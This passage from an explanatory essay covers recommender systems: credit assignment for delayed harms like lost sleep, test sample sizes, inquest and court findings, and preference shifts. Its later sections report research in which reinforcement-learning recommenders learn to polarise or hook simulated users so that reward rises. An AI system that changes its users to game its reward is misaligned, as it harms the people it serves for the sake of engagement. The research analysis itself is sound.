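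Later systems dealt with weaknesses in the first. The relationship between what people do in the app and when they return changes over time, so *AURO* (2023) adds a component that detects the current pattern. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024) builds immediate feedback into the retention model. The newest, *SaFRO* (2026), applies the idea to video search. It again uses a reward that engineers construct, in this case a satisfaction score for each search. It is compared with the two earlier Kuaishou systems using a simulator of next-day returns.

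### A value function is a learned surrogate

A value function gives the expected total future reward from a user's current state. The calculation is nearly the same as for a surrogate index, as a comparison with Spotify's stickiness model shows:

| | Surrogate index | Stickiness model |
|---|---|---|
| Early information | Surrogates and earlier characteristics | The user's tastes and updated record with the show |
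| What it predicts | The long-run outcome | Days of listening over the next 59 days |
| Source of the data | Past users whose outcome is known | Past listeners who found the show at least 60 days ago |
| Main assumption | Once the surrogates are known, the treatment adds no information | Once the record is known, the recommendation adds no information |
| Typical decision | Whether to launch a change | Which show to recommend |

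Both methods therefore depend on how complete their summary of the user is. Maystre and colleagues note that the methods differ mainly in how detailed that summary is. Analysts usually build an index from a few hand-picked measures, while a value function may be a neural network with thousands of inputs. More inputs make a gap in the summary less likely, but they don't help if the app never records the missing information.

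The two methods also treat future recommendations differently. Suppose people who discover a podcast return on 9 days, 3 of them because of later reminders on the home screen. Spotify's Q-function is defined for a particular policy, so 9 is the correct value as long as the reminders continue. If Spotify removed them, the correct value would be 6, and the old estimate would be too high. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes the same error in surrogate indices. If a company that invests in a customer once tends to invest again soon after, the historical relationship between early signals and long-term outcomes includes the effect of the later investments, and the index overestimates the effect of a single new investment.

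Neither method automatically distinguishes what predicts an outcome from what causes it. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *DCEO* that earlier systems have this problem, because ranking items to raise a score that predicts shoppers' spending need not raise the spending itself. For Alibaba's shopping search, they train one network to predict a user's spending from the user's characteristics and the average score of the items they saw. A second network then adjusts how the app calculates the score, so that a given percentage increase in it produces the largest rise in predicted spending. In a 41-day test, sales were 0.36 per cent higher than with the usual score.

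That is a sensible target, but the first network is still trained on ordinary records. Keen shoppers may see higher-scoring items because they search for things they intend to buy. Unless the recorded characteristics account for this, the estimated effect partly reflects differences between people. Sleepless users distort the coefficient on late-night viewing in the same way.

### If the target were wellbeing

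Spotify's method works because a user's total listening can be divided into days with each podcast, which lets the system study each podcast separately. A WHO-5 score can't be divided this way, since it reflects everything the person heard that month and everything else that happened to them. Wellbeing labels would also be scarce. In the data behind *Impatient Bandits*, the median show had 5,800 listeners with complete 60-day histories. If one listener in 1,000 answered a wellbeing survey two months later, that show would have about six answers.

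Early data would also help much less in forecasting wellbeing. In the podcast example, the first ten days of listening are part of the 60-day total and strongly related to the rest, so they reduce the forecast's SD by 40 per cent. If early listening had a correlation of only 0.1 with a show's effect on later wellbeing, even measuring it perfectly would reduce the SD by just 0.5 per cent. The filter would represent this uncertainty accurately, but using it would be little better than waiting for the surveys.

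Pinterest's screening would be the easiest part to reuse. Analysts could look for behaviour that precedes a move from a low WHO-5 score to a high one, instead of a move from rare to frequent use. In the ranking experiment by Stray and colleagues, 3,739 people answered the last survey. If 4 per cent of them had improved that much, analysts would have about 150 cases for screening 1,000 candidate signals, and many signals would look useful by chance.

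Some of the signs in Pinterest's results might also reverse. Pinterest calls a run of related Pins a "rabbit hole" and counts a longer run as positive. But a longer run may only mean that the content is harder to stop viewing, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. Penalising Pins that people abandon at once seems safer, but it also increased the time people spent in Pinterest's test, so it would need the same check.

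Kuaishou's reward conflicts directly with sleep. If someone closes the app at 11 p.m., waking and reopening it at 3 a.m. earns a better reward than reopening it at 7 a.m., because they have been away for four hours instead of eight. Dividing by the predicted gap does not change this, since for any given prediction a shorter absence still earns a better reward.

Replacing return time with a survey answer would remove that conflict but leave the system with almost nothing to learn from. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, a survey 30 days away is 300 visits away. With a discount of 0.95 per visit, the answer would be weighted at about 0.0000002, while the watch-time reward would arrive with every request.

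## Whether a delayed harm can be credited to one recommendation

A day spent listening to a podcast can be credited to that podcast, but a month of poor sleep follows thousands of videos. Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later outcome. With delayed harms, it can fail because the effect of a single video isn't well defined, because the effect can't be determined from the data, however many people they cover, or because a study would need more people than exist.

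### What the effect of one video means

The effect of a video on someone's sleep is the difference between how they sleep after seeing it and how they would have slept if the app had shown something else. A violent clip may look harmful compared with a documentary but not compared with another violent clip. The effect also depends on what the app shows afterwards. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, points out that each choice of alternative action, later policy and time horizon defines a different quantity.

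These choices can be fixed by agreement, but a harder problem arises when videos act together. Suppose someone watches videos A and B before bed and loses 30 minutes of sleep. The table gives three ways this could happen, in minutes of sleep lost:

| How the videos combine | Only A | Only B | Both | Saved by removing A | Shapley share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects add up | 15 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
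| The harm needs both | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Either one is enough | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 15 |

In the second row, removing either video saves all 30 minutes, so the two separate effects add up to 60. In the third, removing either video saves nothing, so the separate effects add up to zero even though the person lost 30 minutes. Harms that appear only after a long build-up are like the second row, because many videos are necessary and no single one is enough to cause the harm.

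The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, always gives shares that add up to the total. It adds the videos one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes:

share of A = ½ × (loss with only A − loss with neither) + ½ × (loss with both − loss with only B)

A's share is 15 minutes in every row, yet removing A would save 15, 30 or 0 minutes, depending on the row. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide blame, but it does not predict what would happen if the app dropped the video. It is also impossible to compute exactly for a long history without further assumptions, because the calculation requires the sleep loss for every subset of the videos a person saw. For someone who sees 7,000 videos in five weeks, there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

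Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, gives up on dividing the total and defines the effect of one decision within a long sequence. The system follows its usual policy throughout, except at one moment:

effect of decision *t* = average outcome if the system acts at *t* − average outcome if it does not

The effect of one recommendation includes everything it leads to, such as a run of similar recommendations later on. It also depends on the policy that chooses the other recommendations. In one of Qian's examples, health prompts become less useful when they arrive in quick succession, so the same prompt has a different effect in a trial that sends more of them.

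Distressing videos could do the opposite. Suppose each one shortens sleep by a second, and each consecutive pair shortens it by two more. In a feed where 5 per cent of videos are distressing, at random positions, each distressing video shortens sleep by an average of 1 + 2 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 1.2 seconds. If half the feed is distressing, the same video shortens sleep by an average of 3 seconds.

According to Maystre and colleagues, if a new policy replaces a small share β of the old policy's choices, credits of this kind sum to the total change in long-run value, with an error proportional to β². In the example, raising the share of distressing videos from 5 to 6 per cent of 200 a day causes a loss of 2.44 seconds, and the credits add up to 2.40. Raising it to 50 per cent causes a loss of 189 seconds, but the credits, calculated under the old feed, add up to only 108. Item-level credit can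 therefore guide small adjustments to a feed, but it cannot account for the harm done by the whole feed.

### Identical records, opposite effects

A well-defined effect may still be invisible in the data. Zhang proves this with a small example that is easy to adapt to the video app. Suppose the ranking model reacts to how fast people scroll, but the app does not save that information. The half of users who are relaxed get a thriller, the tense half get a calm video, and everybody sleeps well. Two explanations fit these records equally well:

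| | Relaxed people | Tense people | Thriller's effect on the share who sleep well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thriller is harmful | Would sleep well after either video | Would have slept badly after the thriller | −50 percentage points |
| The thriller is helpful | Would have slept badly without the thriller | Would sleep well after either video | +50 percentage points |

More records of the same kind would not help, because both explanations predict the same records. The example is extreme, but recommender logs have the same weakness because ranking is meant to show different things to different people.

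Zhang also explains when a comparison does identify an effect. Researchers who train software agents can sometimes restore the exact state before an action, try a different action and compare the results. They can't restore a person's earlier state and show them a different video, so the practical alternative is to choose between two videos at random.

Randomisation can show a video's average effect among people in similar situations, but not whether it harmed a particular person. It also normally requires that the videos shown to one user do not affect another user's outcome, a condition that friends break when they send each other videos.

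### How many people a test would need

Suppose a new feed lowers WHO-5 scores by 0.05 SD over five weeks. This is a large effect to assume for a ranking change, since it is about what Allcott and colleagues found for five extra weeks off Facebook or Instagram altogether. Someone who sees 200 videos a day sees 7,000 in that time. If the videos contribute equally and their effects add up, each is responsible for 0.05 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 0.000007 SD. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect takes:

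people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect² ≈ 15.7 ÷ effect²

| What differs between the groups | Effect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed | 0.05 SD | 6,300 |
| A class of content that makes up 5% of what people see | 0.0025 SD | 2.5 million |
| One video, shown once | 0.000007 SD | 3 × 10¹¹ |

Each group in the last row would need more than 35 times the world's population. The required number of people is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect 7,000 times smaller needs 49 million times as many people.

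It may seem wasteful to test one video at a time when each person sees 7,000. The app could instead toss a coin for every place in the feed, filling it with the new feed's choice or the old one's, and use all of these decisions together. Each person would then get about 3,500 of the new feed's choices, with an SD of √(7,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 42. Analysts would test whether people who happened to get more of them had lower WHO-5 scores:

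people in total = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (0.000007143² × 1,750) ≈ 88 million

Here 1,750 is the square of that SD, and the effect per video has more decimal places than before. The total of 88 million people is 7,000 times the 12,600 needed to compare the two feeds directly. Giving one group the new feed and the other the old one creates a difference of 7,000 videos, whereas the coin tosses create chance differences of a few dozen. The larger study would also measure only the average effect of the new feed's choices and would not identify which videos were worst.

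Real harm is unlikely to be so evenly spread. The next table keeps the average effect of the feed at 0.05 SD but concentrates the harm in some videos, some people or both. The figures are people per group:

| What the app removes | All users are affected equally | Only a tenth are affected, and the app knows who |
|---|---|---|
| The whole new feed | 6,300 | 63 |
| A class with 5% of the videos and all of the harm | 6,300 | 63 |
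| A class with 5% of the videos and 5% of the harm | 2.5 million | 25,000 |
| One video, if 1% of videos do all of the harm | 31 million | 310,000 |
| One video, if all videos do equal harm | 3 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁹ |

If the same average harm falls on only a tenth of users, it is ten times as large for each of them, and a test restricted to them needs a hundredth as many people. This is the most encouraging result in the table, but it depends on identifying vulnerable users before the test. Otherwise the test has to include everyone, and the average effect to detect is still 0.05 SD.

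The app's developers also have to know which class of content to suspect. If they tested 20 classes and corrected for the number of comparisons, each test would need about 1.9 times as many people. The result would also depend on what replaced the removed content. Removing crime stories might not improve sleep if the ranking system replaced them with equally gripping gossip.

### How Spotify made the problem smaller

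Spotify had the same problem with listening time. Maystre and colleagues' comparison with one unhealthy meal is apt because a study can detect the effects of a lasting change of diet but not the effect of a single meal. They add that when a listener takes to a podcast, it is unclear whether to credit the recommendation that led to the discovery, later reminders, or even a playlist the person heard beforehand.

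To show how severe the noise is, they reused data from the test in which each user got one podcast recommendation on the home banner. They compared recommendations chosen by the old system with those chosen by the new one, which is easier than comparing two particular podcasts. Millions of users had received each kind, and other tests had already shown that the two systems differed greatly in the long run. The team estimated the value of a recommendation in three ways:

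- the total time a user spent on all podcasts over the next 60 days;
- the time spent on the recommended podcast alone;
- the chance that the user tried the podcast, multiplied by the average time that people who discover a podcast go on to spend on it. In practice this average would come from a separate dataset, but here the team took it from part of the same test's data.

The first method, which used total listening time, found no statistically significant difference between the two systems even in a sample of 2.56 million. Its standard error was more than 350 times as large as the third method's. Since the data needed grow with the square of the standard error, the first method would need more than 120,000 times as much data as the third to detect a difference of the same size.

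The third method is more precise because it assumes that a recommendation matters only through the listening habit it starts with that one podcast. If that is true, all three methods give the same answer on average, and the third avoids the noise from everything else the person plays. The 120,000-fold figure comes from existing records and measures precision if the assumption holds, so it is not evidence for the assumption. Spotify's live tests provide separate evidence for it, since total podcast listening rose.

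A similar approach to sleep would need an outcome that can be attributed to one video. The app might assume that a video harms sleep only by keeping people up. If showing a particular video at 11 p.m. raised the chance that someone was still watching at 1 a.m. from 20 to 21 per cent, detecting the difference would take about 26,000 people per group, which a large platform could reach in an evening. But the app would have to multiply the extra late viewing by the harm it is assumed to do to wellbeing. That figure has the same weaknesses as any coefficient in a surrogate index, and the calculation would miss the harm from a video that left people awake and upset after they put down the phone.

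### Dividing a late reward among earlier steps

Reinforcement learning researchers have developed methods to help a system learn from rewards that arrive late. These methods attach a number to each step in a sequence, which appears to be exactly what a harm investigation needs. Methods such as SARSA pass a late reward back one step at a time, and *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct the estimates can grow exponentially with the delay.

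They avoid this by paying out the reward early, which they call reward redistribution. A neural network learns from completed sequences to predict the final result, and each step then receives the change in the prediction:

credit for a step = prediction after the step − prediction before it

An evening on the video app might look like this, if the final result is how well the person says they slept, out of 10:

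| Step | Predicted rating afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the evening | 7.0 | – |
| Comedy clip | 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Crime story | 6.5 | −0.6 |
| Second crime story, at 1 a.m. | 6.0 | −0.5 |

The credits add up to −1.0, the whole change in the prediction. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that spreading a reward over a sequence in this way leaves the best policy unchanged, even if the reward is divided poorly. Their system learned much faster than standard methods on artificial tasks with delayed rewards. It also improved scores on Atari games, most clearly on those with delayed rewards.

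The credits are much weaker evidence about harm, because each one is a change in a forecast. The crime story may get −0.6 because it keeps people awake, or because the ranking shows crime stories to people who already sleep badly. In the second case, the video only gives the network information about who is watching. Chance events also affect the credits. If a baby wakes up between two videos and the log records a long pause, the resulting drop in the forecast is assigned to the next step.

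Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a further problem that they call explaining away. If a later state already contains the information needed to predict the result, the network's prediction may not depend on the action that caused it. For example, whether someone is still watching at 1 a.m. predicts poor sleep very well, so the network may attribute the poor sleep to whatever is playing then and not to the series that started automatically at 11 p.m.

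Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, work backwards from the outcome. They compare how often the system had taken an action, given what happened later, with how often it takes that action in general:

hindsight ratio = P(action | situation and later outcome) ÷ P(action | situation)

Suppose the app shows a crime story to 10 per cent of users at 11 p.m., and 15 per cent of the users who sleep badly had seen it. The ratio of the second percentage to the first is 1.5, so by Bayes' rule, users who saw the story were 1.5 times as likely to sleep badly as users in general, for instance 30 per cent instead of 20. One version of the method gives showing the story a credit of 1 − 1/1.5, or one third.

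If chance decided who saw the story, a ratio of 1.5 means that the story caused roughly a third of the bad nights among its viewers. But if the app picked viewers using information missing from the recorded situation, the ratio could be 1.5 even though the story had no effect.

For slow harms, the ratio is also too close to 1 to measure. If one video lowers WHO-5 scores by 0.000007 SD and 10 per cent of all users saw it, then about 10.0001 per cent of the lowest-scoring fifth of users saw it, a ratio of about 1.00001.

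Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) use hindsight to separate an action's effect from luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of Alice, who plays soccer badly with strangers but wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. Ordinary methods reinforce everything Alice did. Their method compares the result with the expected result for a team that includes Megan, so Alice gets almost no credit for winning.

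This adjustment must use only facts that the action did not influence. For sleep, it can usually include whether a baby woke the user at 3 a.m. It should not include whether the user picked up the phone at 3 a.m., because an upsetting video may have caused that, and adjusting for it would remove part of the harm from the estimate. When the condition holds, the estimate stays correct on average and is often less noisy, and never more so.

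That gain is real but far too small here. If outside events explained 90 per cent of the variation in WHO-5 scores, adjusting for them would cut the number of people needed to test one video by a factor of ten, to 30 billion per group. The adjustment also doesn't correct for a record that omits how the app chose viewers. Zhang advises treating the credits from all methods of this kind as predictions until someone has checked them against a real intervention.

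### Harms with a traceable path

These objections apply to small harms that build up over weeks, but not to all harms. Suppose a video shows a dangerous stunt with a household chemical, and one viewer in 1,000 tries it that evening and is injured. If the same injury otherwise happens to one person in a million each day, 10,000 viewers would suffer about ten injuries instead of 0.01. The connection would be clear without an experiment, especially if the injured people had followed the video's instructions. Poor sleep and low mood can't be traced this way because they are common, have many causes and look much the same whatever caused them.

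Research on health apps presents a stronger challenge, because it measures how single messages affect later behaviour. In a micro-randomised trial, an app randomly selects, often hundreds of times per person, whether to send a message. Earlier work such as *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) used these trials to measure short-term responses. Qian extends the approach to outcomes measured at the end of the study.

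Qian applied it to HeartSteps, a six-week trial with 37 sedentary adults. Five times a day, the app checked whether a person was available, which excluded moments when they were driving or already walking. If the person was available, the app suggested a short walk or some stretching with 60 per cent probability. The late outcome was the person's average daily step count in the sixth week.

Sending a prompt at one decision point in the first five weeks raised that count by an estimated 69 steps a day (95 per cent confidence interval −107 to 245). Earlier prompts seemed to matter more. The estimated effect was 344 steps for the first prompt (−74 to 761) and declined for later ones. None of these results is statistically distinguishable from zero.

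The trial shows that researchers can define and identify the delayed effect of a single action by randomising it. But the average estimate is implausibly large. The first five weeks contained 175 decision points, so if the effects simply added up, the prompts together would have raised daily steps by about 175 × 0.6 × 69 ≈ 7,200. If the true total were a more realistic 500, each prompt would account for about five steps, and a similar trial would need roughly 100,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect. A feed makes 40 times as many decisions a day as HeartSteps did, and each one affects wellbeing less directly than a suggestion to walk affects walking.

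### How coroners and courts decide

Public inquiries sometimes conclude, without any of these calculations, that online content contributed to a death. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died from self-harm in November 2017. The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded the inquest in September 2022 and set out his findings in a *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*. He found that Russell had developed a depressive illness and that the platforms she used gave her access to a large amount of material about self-harm and suicide. Their algorithms sometimes led to "binge periods" of images, video clips and text, some of which she had not asked for. Walker found it likely that the material had harmed her mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way".

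To reach this finding, the coroner had to decide what probably contributed to one death, using evidence about that person. Unlike a statistician, the coroner did not have to estimate how large the contribution was or divide it among posts. The report names no single post and attributes the harm to the material as a whole and the way the platforms delivered it. This avoids the problem in the two-video example, where removing one video changes nothing because either would have been enough, yet it is natural to say that both contributed.

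Evidence about average effects would have been little help in such a case. If a feed lowers everyone's WHO-5 score by 0.05 SD, the share of people scoring below the old 20th percentile rises from 20 to 21.4 per cent. Only about one in 15 of those low scores would be due to the feed, so if nothing else is known about a low scorer, the feed is probably not the reason. A coroner knows much more about the person, including what they saw, when they saw it and how they were before.

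An inquest examines a teenager's case because the teenager died, and it does not compare that teenager with similar ones who saw the same material. A coroner can therefore find that a feed contributed to a death without being able to estimate how many deaths a different feed would prevent.

A civil jury in Los Angeles also looked beyond single items when it found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused in June 2026 to overturn the verdict, and Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July. Negligence plaintiffs in California generally have to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, though it need not be the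 only one.

Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the scientific premise behind social media addiction verdicts, and that the lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's content as product defects. The second objection shows why the level of blame matters in law as well as in statistics, since a claim about a post, unlike a claim about the design of the feed or service, concerns something another person wrote.

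### Item, content class, policy and platform

A delayed harm can be confidently credited to a single item only when the harm is acute and there is evidence linking it to that item. The number a learning system assigns to one video may help the system learn, but it does not justify telling a user that the video caused their bad month.

Crediting delayed harm to a class of content is more realistic than crediting it to one recommendation if the class causes much of the harm or the app can identify the people it affects. Otherwise, the obstacle is getting enough survey answers rather than the size of the platform. If one user in 100 answers questions about wellbeing, getting 2.5 million answers per group requires asking 250 million people in each.

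An experiment with several thousand answers per group can attribute an effect of 0.05 SD to one recommendation policy rather than another, provided the groups keep their feeds for long enough. Experiments in which people leave a platform need similar numbers, but they measure the effect of the whole service. To find out whether its recommendations cause harm, a company has to vary them and keep the rest of the service the same.

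## How long-horizon optimisation can change users as well as serve them

What a feed shows people can change what they want, even when nobody can say which video caused the change. This is called a preference shift. Many shifts are welcome, as when someone discovers a love of chess. But if a shift makes people click more or come back sooner, a system that plans ahead earns more reward by causing it, whether or not they are better off.

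### When changing the user pays

Suppose a user of the video app is either settled, with varied interests, or hooked on outrage clips. A settled user clicks on a documentary 50 per cent of the time and on an outrage clip 30 per cent of the time. Each outrage clip has a 20 per cent chance of getting a settled user hooked. A hooked user clicks on outrage clips 80 per cent of the time, ignores everything else and never becomes settled again.

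A learner that counts only the next click shows documentaries, and the user stays settled. A planner compares discounted totals. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, showing documentaries forever is worth 0.50 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5, and a hooked user is worth 0.80 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 8. If *V* is the value of showing a settled user outrage clips from now on, then:

V = 0.30 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × V), so V ≈ 6.2

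The planner therefore starts with clips that the user mostly ignores. In the earlier example, the same kind of calculation favoured a documentary over a clip because the documentary led to more clicks later. Planning moves people towards whichever state yields more reward, and the calculation does not include how they sleep in that state.

Slower changes pay only over longer horizons. If each clip hooks a settled user with probability *p*, steering beats documentaries only when:

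γ > 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5p)

If a clip has a 20% chance of hooking the user (*p* = 0.2), the planner has to plan only about four videos ahead to gain from steering. If the chance is one in 1,000, it has to plan about 670 videos ahead, or more than three days at 200 videos a day, so a recommender with γ = 0.9 would not steer that user. A system that planned 30 days ahead, as it must to count a month of poor sleep, would gain from steering even if only about one clip in 9,000 hooked anyone. Lengthening the horizon without adding the late harm to the reward could therefore leave users worse off.

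### What happened to simulated users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. Alice is therefore more likely to click on an article about federal politics, even though the two have identical records. Interests that the system never observes thus affect its reward, and its recommendations can affect those interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect people's preferences.

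They tested this with a recommender that makes each user 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. Each article from the opposing side multiplies the user's chance of clicking on their own side by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a ceiling of 75 per cent. The researchers based this on evidence that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation. If the factor were always 1.2, four right-wing articles would raise the chance to the ceiling. Showing only left-wing articles after that would bring the user's total to about 20 clicks, compared with 12 if every article had been left-wing.

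A standard Q-learning system learned this strategy. It used roughly the first quarter of the sequence to infer the user's politics, then showed mostly articles from the opposing side in the second quarter and articles from the user's own side for the rest. It did the same with types of user it had not been trained on. It showed mostly centrist articles to centrists, whom it could not polarise in the simulation.

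A crude alternative policy picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful one. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider it an added reason for concern that this policy earned similar rewards, because training kept producing the manipulative policy when others did about as well. The comparison is imperfect, because the crude policy also polarised its users, though not by design, since about a third of ten random articles come from the opposing side.

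Such an incentive can also appear without planning. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system judged on predicting clicks can improve either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. A learner that considers only the present step should miss the second route. To check this, they built a small test in which cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point on the next step, so a learner with a discount factor of zero should never cooperate.

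Ordinary learners passed the test, but many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. A learner that has been cooperating is receiving the benefits when the learners are compared, so it gets copied. Even plain Q-learning with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating in three of five runs, because its current action tended to match its previous one and it credited the earlier action's benefits to the current one.

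They also simulated a news service in which showing an article increases interest in its topic, and users who like what they see come more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The service usually ended up with a single type of user. Moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, worked in the small tests but not in the news service.

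A company that tries many rankings and keeps the one with the best retention after three months is doing something similar to long-horizon optimisation by hand. It could end up choosing a feed that changes people, although none of the rankings itself optimises for long-term outcomes.

In the third set of simulations, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure and prevent preference shifts (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*). They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Simulated users gradually adopted preferences that the feed made easier to satisfy. Their choices were more predictable when their preferences pointed in certain directions, so a recommender got more engagement by shifting their preferences in those directions.

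The penalised version of the system maximises the sum of three scores for each item a user chooses: how well it suits the user's preferences now, how well it would have suited their preferences at the start, and how well it would suit the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. The third is a rough stand-in for how people would change without a recommender. Over ten steps, the totals were:

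| System | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement by giving people things that their earlier selves would not have valued at all. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a platform that works for months to gain 0.2 per cent would consider it large.

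A real platform can't observe preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model ranked the penalised and unpenalised long-horizon systems correctly but overrated the unpenalised one, which is the most important to detect. For an unpenalised system trained on simulated users, it estimated a combined score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36.

In all three studies, the researchers wrote the preference shift into the simulation, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting where a long-horizon system would act on the incentive to shift preferences. The results show that standard methods can find a way to increase reward by changing users when one exists. None of the three studies measured how people respond to months of recommendations, which determines how often such opportunities exist on a real platform and how large the shifts would be.

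### Which preferences should count

Comparing today's choices with yesterday's preferences assumes that the earlier preferences deserve some authority. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalises the problem by replacing the single reward function of a standard Markov decision process with a family of reward functions, one for each set of preferences a person might have. Two of these functions can score the same step differently.

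Suppose the settled user would give an evening of documentaries 5 points and an evening of outrage clips 1, while the same person, once hooked, would give them 2 and 6. The app can show ten evenings of documentaries, or ten evenings of clips that get the user hooked after the first:

| Whose judgement counts | Documentaries | Outrage clips |
|---|---|---|
| The user at the start | 50 | 10 |
| The user on each evening | 50 | 55 |
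| The user at the end | 50 | 60 |

Only the first rule rejects the clips. Rewards based on engagement follow the second, and a survey at the end follows the third, because the feed has already changed the person who answers it. A method designed to satisfy people's preferences can therefore reward questionable influence over them, as the 2024 paper warns.

Always deferring to the user's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem. If the clips were operas and the user came to love them, the numbers could be exactly the same, and this rule would reject a change that most people would welcome. Measures of sleep or attention avoid some of this difficulty, because an hour of lost sleep can be counted without reference to the user's taste in videos, but someone still has to decide how much that hour is worth.

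### Why a compulsive user can look loyal

Retention seems a safer reward than clicks, since people should stop returning to a service that does them no good. That depends on why they return. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every item two values for each user: enrichment, the benefit of consuming it, and temptation, its immediate pull. People choose the option with the highest score:

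choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The options include anything the person could do instead of using the app. In the simulations, λ is typically about 0.25 when people choose and 0.75 when they rate something afterwards, on the assumption that rating involves more reflection.

With λ = 0.25 and invented values, suppose that sleep has an enrichment of 8 and a choice score of 3.5, while a betting app has an enrichment of 0 and a choice score of 4.5. The last two columns give the enrichment the user ends up with:

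| The video app recommends | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | If the alternative is sleep | If the alternative is betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outrage clip | 1 | 8 | 6.25 | 1 | 1 |
| A popular science show | 4 | 5 | 4.75 | 4 | 4 |
| A documentary | 6 | 3 | 3.75 | 6 | 0 |
| A recorded lecture | 5 | 1 | 2.00 | 8 | 0 |

At 1 a.m. the lecture is the best recommendation, because the user won't watch it and will go to bed. If the alternative to watching is betting, the lecture and the documentary are both useless, and the science show does the most good. Recommending an additional item can also do harm, as when adding the outrage clip alongside the lecture at 1 a.m. cuts the user's benefit from 8 to 1.

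Anwar and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best policy is to recommend the single item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the user does something else:

expected enrichment = chance of choosing the item × its enrichment + chance of not choosing it × average enrichment of the alternative

In simulations with 1,000 users, this rule did better than recommending by clicks, ratings, enrichment or temptation alone. When the alternatives were worse than the app, recommending by clicks beat recommending by ratings because it at least kept people away from those alternatives. A test using film ratings gave a similar result, but the researchers had to simulate the choices. To use the method in practice, a platform would also have to ask people how good their alternatives are.

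The model describes which item people choose rather than whether they come back, but opening an app is also a choice among alternatives. Someone who opens the video app every night at 1 a.m. and watches outrage clips has perfect retention but gets 1 instead of 8. Users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model would quit, but real people may keep coming back if temptation also governs the decision to visit.

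The *Digital addiction* experiment suggested that use is also partly a habit. A system rewarded over many visits for how quickly users come back therefore earns more by building that habit. Its reward does not distinguish habits people are glad of from those they are trying to break.

### Penalties that ignore changing preferences

An obvious precaution is to subtract something from the reward when people come to harm. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, show how this can have no effect at all. In their model, the platform never recommends harmful content, but a user who rejects its recommendations looks for something elsewhere and may find it there. If *c* is the chance of a click and *h* is the share of these outside choices that are harmful, the chance of harm is (1 − c) × h. With a penalty of λ (here the size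 of the penalty, not the weight on enrichment), the system maximises:

c − λ(1 − c)h = c(1 + λh) − λh

If preferences are fixed, so is *h*, and the expression is largest when *c* is largest, so the system maximises clicks however large the penalty.

If people develop a taste for what they watch, *h* depends on the recommendations. Suppose violent films make users more likely to look for harmful material elsewhere and comedies make them less likely to. With λ = 5 and click rates that stay the same:

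| The app recommends | Chance of a click | h at first | Score at first | h after some months | Score after some months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent films | 60% | 5% | 0.500 | 20% | 0.200 |
| Comedies | 55% | 5% | 0.438 | 2% | 0.505 |

A system that treats users' preferences as fixed chooses the violent films, and the penalty in its formula makes it look safer than it is. Chee and colleagues prove that the natural fix, alternating between finding the best policy for current preferences and updating those preferences, can end up arbitrarily far from the best policy. Their own method calculates how changing the policy alters the preferences that users eventually settle into. In a test with real film ratings and simulated behaviour, it did up to 77 per cent better than the alternatives.

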